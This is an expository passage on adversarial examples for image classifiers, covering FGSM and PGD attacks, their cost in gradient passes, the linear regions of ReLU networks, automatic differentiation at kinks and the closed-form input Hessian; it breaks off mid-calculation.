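# The derivatives of piecewise-linear neural networks and the cost of computing adversarial examples

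## Adversarial examples as an optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, and the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

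Finding an adversarial example is a search problem. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change each one slightly, but most of the possible changes do not affect the prediction. Attackers therefore usually use the network's derivatives, which give a direction in which to change all the numbers at once. How often they must recompute the derivatives depends on the shape of the function the network represents. Many of the classifiers in this literature consist of linear layers with a ReLU, the function max(0, t), between them. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into many small regions, and within each region the outputs are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

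### Classifiers, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input $x$, here a list of $d$ pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one score for each of $K$ classes. These scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the logits, and the prediction is the class with the largest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct class $y$ receives:

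$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad L(x,y)=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The margin is $z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i$, the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Suppose a three-class network gives logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. The margin is 2, the correct class has probability 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If an attacker shifts the logits to 2, 3 and 1, the margin falls to −1, the loss rises to 1.41 and the prediction is wrong.

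The loss usually falls as the margin rises, but only the sign of the margin determines whether the prediction is correct. A loss below log 2 guarantees a correct prediction, since the correct class then has more than half the probability, and a loss above log $K$ guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the loss also depends on the scale of the logits. For example, multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 1 by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but reduces the loss from 0.17 to about two billionths.

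### The two attack problems

Write $\delta$ for the change to the input. One way to attack is to fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and make the loss as large as possible within it:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\;\;x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

The other is to look for the smallest change that alters the class:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad\arg\max_i z_i(x+\delta)\neq y,\;\;x+\delta\in[0,1]^d.$$

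*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 102 attack implementations, calls the two families FixedBudget and MinNorm. A targeted attack must also make the network predict one particular wrong class.

The symbol $\|\delta\|_p$ stands for a norm, a measure of size. The two most common are the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_2$ norm, which is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. In an image of four pixels, changing each by 0.03 gives an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.03 and an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.06, whereas changing only one pixel by 0.06 gives 0.06 in both. Changing more pixels by the same amount increases the $\ell_2$ norm but not the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ norm lets the attacker spread a faint change over the whole image.

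The gap between the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ lengths of a perturbation widens with the size of the image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the standard budgets for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, as 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. For the larger images of ImageNet, it gives an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget.

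Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within the budget $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) expresses it through the second attack problem, as the fraction of inputs whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. Solving that problem exactly for every test input would therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget. Attacks rarely solve it exactly, because they can return a perturbation that is not the smallest or miss one that exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can only lower it.

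Defended models are still much less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. In Bunzel's survey of CIFAR-10 models, the most robust model at a perturbation size of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. The 98 defended models in that category average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

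### The input gradient and the input Hessian

The input gradient $g=\nabla_xL(x,y)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number increases, with the network's weights held fixed. Software first does a forward pass, which runs the network from input to loss and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts with the derivative of the loss with respect to itself, which is 1, and goes through the same operations in reverse, multiplying by the local derivative of each. Where a value was used by several later operations, the backward pass adds their contributions.

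The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through $y=\ln x_1+x_1x_2-\sin x_2$ at the point (2, 5). The forward pass gives 0.693 for the logarithm, 10 for the product and −0.959 for the sine, so $y=11.652$. The backward pass then computes both derivatives. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 1/2 from the logarithm plus 5 from the product, or 5.5. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 2 from the product minus 0.284 from the sine, or 1.716. According to the survey, computing a full gradient takes a constant multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function once, typically two to three times as much, however many inputs there are. Estimating the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image by changing each number in turn would take 3,072 extra forward passes. The backward method needs more memory, however, because it stores intermediate values.

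A gradient describes the loss at one point. How quickly it goes out of date as the input moves is the business of the input Hessian $H$, the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives. For a small enough change on which the loss is smooth,

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta .$$

The last term is the curvature. If it is negligible along the whole path, the first gradient remains accurate and the attacker can take one long step. If it is large, the gradient soon changes direction, so an optimiser has to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

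Newton's method accounts for curvature by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$, so it typically needs fewer steps. But $H$ has about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Quasi-Newton methods such as BFGS estimate the curvature from differences between successive gradients, and a limited-memory version, L-BFGS, avoids storing the full matrix. An attacker who needs only the product of $H$ with a single vector can get it with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. For ReLU networks, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) proved in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* that $H$ has no negative eigenvalues at almost every input.

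### FGSM and PGD

Drop the curvature term, and the fixed-budget problem in the $\ell_\infty$ norm becomes trivial. To make $g^{\top}\delta$ as large as possible when no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, push every entry to the limit in the direction of its own derivative. That is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

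$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x,y)\big).$$

The attacker computes one gradient, $g$, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its entry in $g$. To first order, the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $g$'s entries. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the same reasoning gives a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $g$.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats a smaller version of this step:

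$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The starting point $x^0$ is the original image or a random point within the budget. Each round computes a fresh gradient at the current point and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest allowed image, which for $\ell_\infty$ means clipping each value so that it stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1. (The name says descent although the attacker is climbing; the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

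### Counting the cost in passes

FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass, and $T$ steps of PGD take about $2T$ passes. Researchers count passes because running time varies with the hardware and iterations are not comparable between attacks. Some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings, and Cinà and colleagues found implementations that used two backward passes in an iteration when one was enough. They limited attacks to 2,000 passes per image, enough for a plain gradient attack to run the 1,000 steps common in earlier work.

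An evaluator can measure robustness more accurately by using more passes. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 residual network to resist attack and tested it at a budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. An evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have overestimated the network's robustness by ten percentage points.

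Evaluating with few attack steps can also rank two models in the wrong order. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with an excessive penalty on large weights. After five steps of PGD, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty, so the penalised network appeared somewhat more robust. After 100 steps, the penalised network's accuracy was below 0.1%.

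Thorough evaluation takes so much computation that researchers sometimes run reduced versions. Scionis and colleagues count up to 7,566 passes per image for AutoAttack, so a model that withstood every attack could require some 76 million passes for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports testing on a quarter of the images and running 40 steps instead of 100 because computing power was limited. It also omits one of the four attacks, but on the ground that this attack was too weak to threaten the models under test. It justifies the shorter runs by arguing that vulnerable images tend to fall early and that extra steps add little on the others. That is plausible for many models, but the number of steps needed varies with the network. In *SDM* (2026), the gradient attack from AutoAttack levelled off only after 500 iterations against a defended 34-layer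 network. Reporting accuracy under one fixed PGD attack as "robust accuracy" remains common, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that such figures are particularly sensitive to how the evaluator configured the attack.

Whoever trains a network on attacks pays on a larger scale. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a problem with two layers,

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

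where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the fixed-budget attack, and the trainer has to solve it afresh for each example every time that example comes round, because the weights have changed in the meantime. With the seven PGD steps that they used on CIFAR-10, every weight update needs seven forward and backward passes for the attack and one more pair for the update itself, about eight times the cost of ordinary training. An attack that did the same work in one step would bring the factor down to two.

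### From L-BFGS to a single step

The first attack was a long way from one step. Szegedy and colleagues posed the minimum-norm problem with a chosen target class $l$. Since they could not solve it exactly, they replaced the hard constraint with a penalty, minimising

$$c\,\|\delta\|+L(x+\delta,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,$$

and searched along values of $c$ for the one that gave the closest image of the target class. Each trial value meant a complete run of L-BFGS. (The version in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) uses the squared distance.) The method would be exact if the loss were convex in the input, and for a neural network it is an approximation.

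On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarial change with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel was enough on average to reduce a small two-layer sigmoid network's accuracy on its training images from perfect to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are rare but scattered densely through the input space, like the rational numbers among the reals, so random sampling would almost never find one.

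A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded instead that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is sufficient to produce adversarial examples, without pockets or exotic nonlinearity. For a linear score $w^{\top}x$ with $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ raises the score by $\varepsilon mn$, which grows with the number of inputs although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the score rises by 4.8. A perturbation of the same size with random signs shifts it by only about 0.09, because most of the changes cancel. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen, since designers choose components such as the ReLU for linear behaviour that makes training easy.

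This linear explanation accounts for a result from the 2013 experiments, where a distortion of 0.062 fooled a purely linear classifier, hardly more than the two-layer network needed. It also predicts that one gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the $\ell_\infty$ budget exactly. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, it raised the error rate of a classifier for 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Against a maxout network, which is piecewise linear like the ReLU network, the same single step gave an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the logits along the FGSM direction and described them as "conspicuously piecewise linear".

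The success rates are weaker evidence for linearity than they look. A step only has to cross the nearest decision boundary somewhere to fool a classifier, and it may do so even if the gradient has changed a lot by the end of the step, especially with a budget as large as 0.25. Finding the worst point within the budget requires a more accurate gradient. Twenty-step PGD beats FGSM by ten points on the network of Mądry and colleagues because it finds adversarial examples that the first gradient misses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested linearity directly and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions. An attack that takes two passes on a linear model may therefore take two or two thousand on a network, depending on how far from the image the first gradient remains reliable and on what the attacker has to do beyond that distance.

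## Why a ReLU network is affine inside each region

The gradients of a ReLU network's logits with respect to the input stay constant until one of its units switches. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Both operations are linear, and the network is nonlinear only because its input determines which one each unit applies. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of linear layers, which is equivalent to a single linear layer.

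### From activation pattern to matrix

The number that a hidden unit receives before applying the ReLU is its pre-activation. The unit is on if this number is positive and off otherwise, and the list of on and off states at an input is the activation pattern. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, turn the pattern into matrices. For each hidden layer $l$, let $\Sigma^{(l)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by this mask does exactly what the ReLUs do at that input. With weight matrices $W^{(l)}$ and constant terms (biases) $b^{(l)}$, the logits of a network with two hidden layers are

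$$z=W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}\Big(W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}\big(W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}\big)+b^{(2)}\Big)+b^{(3)}.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives $z=Vx+a$, where

$$V=W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}W^{(1)},\qquad a=W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}W^{(2)}\Sigma^{(1)}b^{(1)}+W^{(3)}\Sigma^{(2)}b^{(2)}+b^{(3)}.$$

Each additional layer adds one weight matrix and one mask to the product. The input affects $V$ and $a$ only through the masks, so all inputs with the same activation pattern share the same $V$ and $a$. Inside the region these inputs form, the rows of $V$ are the gradients of the logits, so $V$ is the Jacobian.

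A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes is small enough to work through by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad z_1=2h_1+h_2,\quad z_2=h_1-h_2+0.5.$$

If the first class is correct, the margin is $z_1-z_2=h_1+2h_2-0.5$. At $x=(1,\,0.5)$ both pre-activations are 0.5, so both units are on and the mask is the identity matrix. Then

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

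The logits are 1.5 and 0.5 and the margin is 1. The gradient of the margin is the first row of $V$ minus the second, which is (3, −1). The other three patterns give three other functions:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Region | Logits $z_1,\;z_2$ | Margin | Gradient of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1+x_2>1,\;x_1>x_2$ | $3x_1+x_2-2,\;\;2x_2-0.5$ | $3x_1-x_2-1.5$ | (3, −1) |
| on | off | $x_1+x_2>1,\;x_1\le x_2$ | $2x_1+2x_2-2,\;\;x_1+x_2-0.5$ | $x_1+x_2-1.5$ | (1, 1) |
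| off | on | $x_1+x_2\le1,\;x_1>x_2$ | $x_1-x_2,\;\;-x_1+x_2+0.5$ | $2x_1-2x_2-0.5$ | (2, −2) |
| off | off | $x_1+x_2\le1,\;x_1\le x_2$ | $0,\;\;0.5$ | $-0.5$ | (0, 0) |

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the kinks lie along the two diagonals of a square and divide it into four triangular regions. The affine functions on neighbouring triangles agree along their shared edge. For instance, the first two margins in the table both equal $2x_1-1.5$ on the line $x_1=x_2$. The margin is therefore continuous, but its gradient jumps at the edges.

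### The region as a polytope

Every pre-activation inside a region is itself an affine function of the input, by the same argument as for the logits. Write it as $v_i^{\top}u+a_i$ for unit $i$ at a point $u$, and let $s_i$ be +1 if the unit is on at $x$ and −1 if it is off. The unit keeps its state as long as its pre-activation keeps its sign, so the region around $x$, with its edges included, is

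$$Q(x)=\{u:\;s_i\,(v_i^{\top}u+a_i)\ge 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N\},$$

with one inequality for each of the $N$ hidden units. For images, the limits on pixel values add two more per pixel. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary, and the points that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope, although it may extend to infinity in some directions.

Each region is convex, so if two images have the same activation pattern, every image on the straight line between them has it too. An attacker can therefore compare the patterns before and after a step, which takes little compute. If they match, the logits' gradients did not change anywhere along the step.

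Units in the first hidden layer switch on or off at flat boundaries, but the boundaries of deeper units can bend. Suppose the example had a second hidden layer with one unit, whose pre-activation was the margin. That unit would switch where the margin is zero, which is also the boundary between the two predictions. This boundary follows $x_1-x_2=0.25$ in the bottom triangle, $3x_1-x_2=1.5$ in the right-hand one and $x_1+x_2=1.5$ in the top one, and never enters the left-hand one. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that such a boundary can bend only where a unit in an earlier layer switches.

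Most of the $N$ inequalities are usually redundant, because other units switch first. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights, the regions of a fully connected network with $d$ inputs have at most $2d$ faces on average, whatever its width and depth. For example, the regions of a network with 3,072 inputs and 100,000 hidden units would have at most 6,144 faces on average. To test whether an inequality forms a face, they relax it slightly and use a linear program to find the point farthest in its direction that satisfies the relaxed inequality and all the others. The inequality forms a face if this point violates its original version.

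The average weights all regions equally, including the many that contain no data. Gaines and Bi found that regions containing training examples tended to have more than $2d$ faces, both in small networks trained on house prices and in the last layers of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack starts from an image similar to the training images, so it may well start in a region with more than $2d$ faces.

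### Convolution, normalisation and pooling

Image classifiers contain other kinds of layer, but most are affine. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) cover the common ones in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. A convolution is multiplication by a matrix in which many entries are zero and others repeat. A skip connection adds an earlier layer's output to a later one, and average pooling multiplies each entry in a window by the same fraction and sums the results. None of these layers adds an inequality to those that define the region.

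Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation. At inference, both are stored constants, so the layer is affine. During training, the layer computes them from the current batch of images, so it is not affine in its input.

Max pooling returns the largest value in each window, so the entry it selects depends on the input. Inside a region the selection is fixed, and pooling is the same as multiplying the window by a row with a single 1. If the second of four entries is the largest, the row is (0, 1, 0, 0), and it stays valid as long as the second entry is at least as large as each of the other three. A two-by-two window adds these three inequalities to the ones that define the region. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so that constant replaces the zeros in the mask. Networks with smooth activation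 functions have no such masks and are not piecewise linear.

### How many regions there are

With $N$ hidden units there are $2^N$ conceivable activation patterns, so a ReLU network can have at most $2^N$ regions, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, point out. Usually no input produces most of these patterns. One hidden layer of $n$ units cuts the input space with $n$ hyperplanes, which form at most

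$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions. For the example this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which equals $2^2$. With two inputs and 24 units in a single layer, it is only 301, compared with a ceiling of about 16.8 million.

Deeper networks can have many more regions because their layers can fold the input space. Montúfar and colleagues choose one layer's weights so that it maps several stretches of an input coordinate onto the same interval. Any kink the next layer makes in that interval appears once in every stretch, and each additional layer multiplies the number of regions again. With the same 24 units arranged in three layers of eight, their construction has at least 9,472 regions. The maximum number of regions grows even faster when there are many inputs. According to *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it is at least of the order of $2^{2N/3}$ if the input dimension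 is at least a third of the layer width.

These figures hold for weights chosen to produce as many regions as possible. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied random and trained weights instead. A known construction makes a sawtooth with $2^n$ teeth from $3n+4$ units. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared.

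They explain this by following one unit along a line. The unit creates a kink wherever its pre-activation crosses zero. To create many kinks, the pre-activation must oscillate around zero, which takes either very large gradients or a carefully chosen bias. With ordinary weights, each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of kinks, rather than splitting every existing piece in two.

These kinks are easy to find exactly. If a first-layer unit has pre-activation $q$ at one end of a line and $r$ at the other, with opposite signs, it switches at the fraction $q/(q-r)$ of the way along. On the line from (1, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.4) in the example, the pre-activations go from 0.5 and 0.5 to −0.4 and −0.2, so $h_1$ switches 56% of the way along and $h_2$ switches at 71%. The margin falls from 1 to −0.28 on the first piece and to −0.5 on the second, and is constant on the third. For deeper networks,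 *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* repeats the calculation layer by layer within each piece. This often takes only seconds for networks with over 60,000 units, since most units do not switch on the line.

Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through the 784-dimensional input space of MNIST, using fully connected networks that reached 95% to 98% accuracy. Before training, the number of regions on a line was close to the number of hidden units. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its initial value over 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

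In their work on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extended the argument to more dimensions. They proved that for random weights the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most $(TN)^d/d!$ for some constant $T$, if the number of hidden units $N$ is at least the number of inputs $d$. Over the whole input space, they expect about $N^d/d!$ regions. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this gives 4,608, and their networks had about that many before training. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) quotes an upper bound of the order of $n^{Ld}$ for $L$ layers of width $n$, which would allow about a billion regions in the same networks. When Hanin and Rolnick trained the networks to memorise random labels, a task on which extra regions should help, the number of regions rose by only a small factor.

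These networks were small, but exact counts from 2026 fit the same formula. Gaines and Bi enumerated every region of networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 units, and found 5.03 million on average. The formula gives 8.9 million, while 64 units have $2^{64}$, or about 18 billion billion, conceivable on/off patterns. They estimated that the shortest route between any two regions of such a network crosses at most about 71 boundaries.

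Even the smaller estimate gives an image classifier far too many regions for an attacker to go through them all. With 3,072 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, $N^d/d!$ has nearly 6,000 digits, while $2^N$ has more than 30,000. The theorem also assumes that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks. Hanin and Rolnick believe it extends to them but did not check the details. If a network has fewer units than inputs, as with 96 units on MNIST, the bound reverts to $2^N$ and gives no reason to expect fewer regions in the full input space. The counts along lines are more useful for attacks, since each step of an attack follows a line.

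*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even for a single hidden layer, which means that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely held conjecture is false. The paper also identifies six definitions of a linear region in the literature. Some are based on the activation pattern, as here, and others only on the network's function. One example in the paper is a network with six hidden units and seven activation patterns, two of which occur only on a line or at a point, but its function has only three different affine pieces.

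Neighbouring regions with different activation patterns can have the same affine function, so a count of patterns can overstate how often the gradient changes. Even when the functions differ, the difference may be small. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions had similar affine functions.

### What software returns on a kink

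The gradient may not exist at a kink, but automatic differentiation returns a vector there anyway. To do this, it needs a value for the derivative of the ReLU at zero. The main software libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, all use 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021). At the point (0.75, 0.75) in the example, the pre-activation of $h_2$ is zero, and the margin's gradient is (3, −1) on one side of the kink and (1, 1) on the other. The software treats $h_2$ as off and returns (1, 1). If it used a derivative $s$ between 0 and 1 instead, it would return $(1+2s,\;1-2s)$, which lies between the two gradients.

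The usual generalisation of the gradient to such points is the Clarke subdifferential. It contains the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of these limits, so here it is the line segment from (3, −1) to (1, 1). Automatic differentiation can return a value outside this set. For example, the expression $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t)+t$, which Bertoin and colleagues use to imitate other values of $s$, is zero for every $t$, so its derivative is also zero. But at $t=0$ the software takes the derivative of each ReLU to be 0 and that of the last term to be 1, so it returns 1.

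*Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) points out that the result of differentiating a program at a kink depends on how the program is written, not only on the function it computes. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, attributes the problem to the chain rule. For Clarke subdifferentials, the rule holds only as an inclusion, so multiplying elements of two functions' subdifferentials can give a vector outside the subdifferential of their composition.

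A weaker concept, the conservative field, does describe what the software computes. It assigns a set of vectors to every point, and *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning* (2019) uses it to model automatic differentiation. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) give its defining property: at almost every moment along any reasonably regular path, the function's rate of change equals the product of the path's velocity with any vector in the set. A wrong vector at an isolated kink therefore does not affect the total change that the gradients predict along the path. These vectors also equal the ordinary gradient at almost every point. Software could not easily detect the exceptions, because deciding whether a ReLU program is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard,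 as Bolte and colleagues prove.

In exact arithmetic, a randomly chosen input would never land on a kink, but computers round, and a very small pre-activation can become exactly zero. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, and compared the gradients with respect to the weights for $s=0$ and $s=1$ over the whole of MNIST. The gradients never differed in 64-bit arithmetic, but they differed somewhere in the dataset for 40% of the weight sets in 32-bit arithmetic, the usual default, and for all of them in 16-bit. Since each weight set was tested on the whole dataset, an attacker working on one image in 32-bit arithmetic would rarely encounter the problem by chance. But some zeros are systematic. For example, a first-layer filter without a bias has a pre-activation of exactly zero wherever it covers a completely black patch.

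### Using the matrix without storing it

The matrix $V$ for the logits has one row per class and one column per input. It has 30,720 entries for a ten-class CIFAR-10 network and about 150 million for a network with 1,000 classes and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Computing the larger matrix one row at a time takes 1,000 backward passes. The inequalities that define the region need far more space, because each hidden unit has its own row $v_i$. Croce and Hein's 2018 attack used these matrices explicitly on networks of up to 10,000 units. The largest network that Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked a year later had over 2.8 million units. With 3,072 inputs, the rows $v_i$ for that network would contain 8.6 billion numbers, which take up 34 gigabytes in 32-bit precision.

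An attack needs only products of these matrices with vectors. To find how the logits respond when the input moves in a direction $u$, the software multiplies from the right,

$$Vu=W^{(3)}\big(\Sigma^{(2)}(W^{(2)}(\Sigma^{(1)}(W^{(1)}u)))\big),$$

so that every intermediate result is a vector. This is a Jacobian-vector product, and it costs about as much as a forward pass. In the example, the direction (−1, 1) gives (−2, 2). The first logit falls by 2 and the second rises by 2 for each unit of distance along $u$, so the margin falls by 4.

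Multiplying from the left gives the gradient of a weighted sum of the logits in one backward pass. Weights of 1 and −1 give the gradient of the margin, (3, −1). For the cross-entropy loss the weights are the probabilities, with 1 subtracted from that of the correct class:

$$\nabla_xL=V^{\top}(p-e_y),$$

where $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. At (1, 0.5) the correct class has probability 0.73, so the weights are −0.27 and 0.27 and the input gradient is (−0.81, 0.27). Bolte and colleagues prove that the backward pass stays cheap for any number of inputs even when the network has kinks.

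A forward product also gives the distance to the edge of the region. Passing $u$ through the layers gives the rate $r_i$ at which each hidden unit's pre-activation $q_i$ changes. The pre-activation reaches zero after a distance of $-q_i/r_i$, and the smallest positive value over all the units is the distance to the first switch. From (1, 0.5) in the direction (−1, 1), the rates are 0 and −2, so $h_1$ never switches and $h_2$ switches at a distance of 0.25. Croce and colleagues use products like these to handle all the inequalities of a region without writing them out. Their attack, which solves for the smallest perturbation inside one region at a time, can therefore run on a graphics processor whenever the network fits in the processor's memory.

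## The second and higher derivatives of the loss

Inside a linear region, the logits are affine, but the cross-entropy loss still curves because softmax and the logarithm are smooth and nonlinear. The class probabilities $p$ and the Jacobian $J$ (the region's matrix $V$) completely determine this curvature, so an attacker who has both learns nothing more about the region from second derivatives. The gradient jumps at a kink, but derivatives of any order at a point inside a region don't reveal the jump.

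### The closed form of the input Hessian

The input gradient is $g=J^{\top}(p-e_y)$. A small move of the input can change it in two ways, by changing the probabilities or by changing the Jacobian. The product rule gives one term for each:

$$H=J^{\top}\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}\,J+\sum_i\big(p_i-[i=y]\big)\,\nabla_x^2z_i,$$

where $[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The sum contains the second derivatives of the logits, which are zero inside a region. A network with one hidden layer shows how this depends on the activation function $\phi$. If $z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\phi(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)$, then

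$$\nabla_x^2z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,\phi''(w_j^{\top}x+b_j)\,w_jw_j^{\top}.$$

The ReLU is linear on both sides of zero, so $\phi''$ is zero unless a unit's input is exactly zero. For smooth activation functions, the term in $\phi''$ remains, and *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses this dependence to argue that strongly curved activation functions make networks less robust.

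Many optimisers that use second derivatives approximate the Hessian by its first term, the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) calls the omitted term the "Nonlinear Modeling Error". That paper studies derivatives with respect to the weights, for which the term does not vanish even in ReLU networks, because weights in different layers multiply one another. When the derivatives are taken with respect to the input, the Gauss-Newton matrix of a ReLU network is the exact Hessian, as *Beyond Folklore* (2019) points out.

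What remains is the derivative of softmax. Raising logit $j$ changes probability $i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ if $i=j$ and $-p_ip_j$ otherwise. In matrix form this is $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Therefore

$$H=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J.$$

A 2018 proof by Yao and colleagues contains the components of this formula. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) writes it out and uses it to study saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a prediction.

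In the two-input example, the point (1, 0.5) has a margin of 1 and probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Their product is 0.197, so

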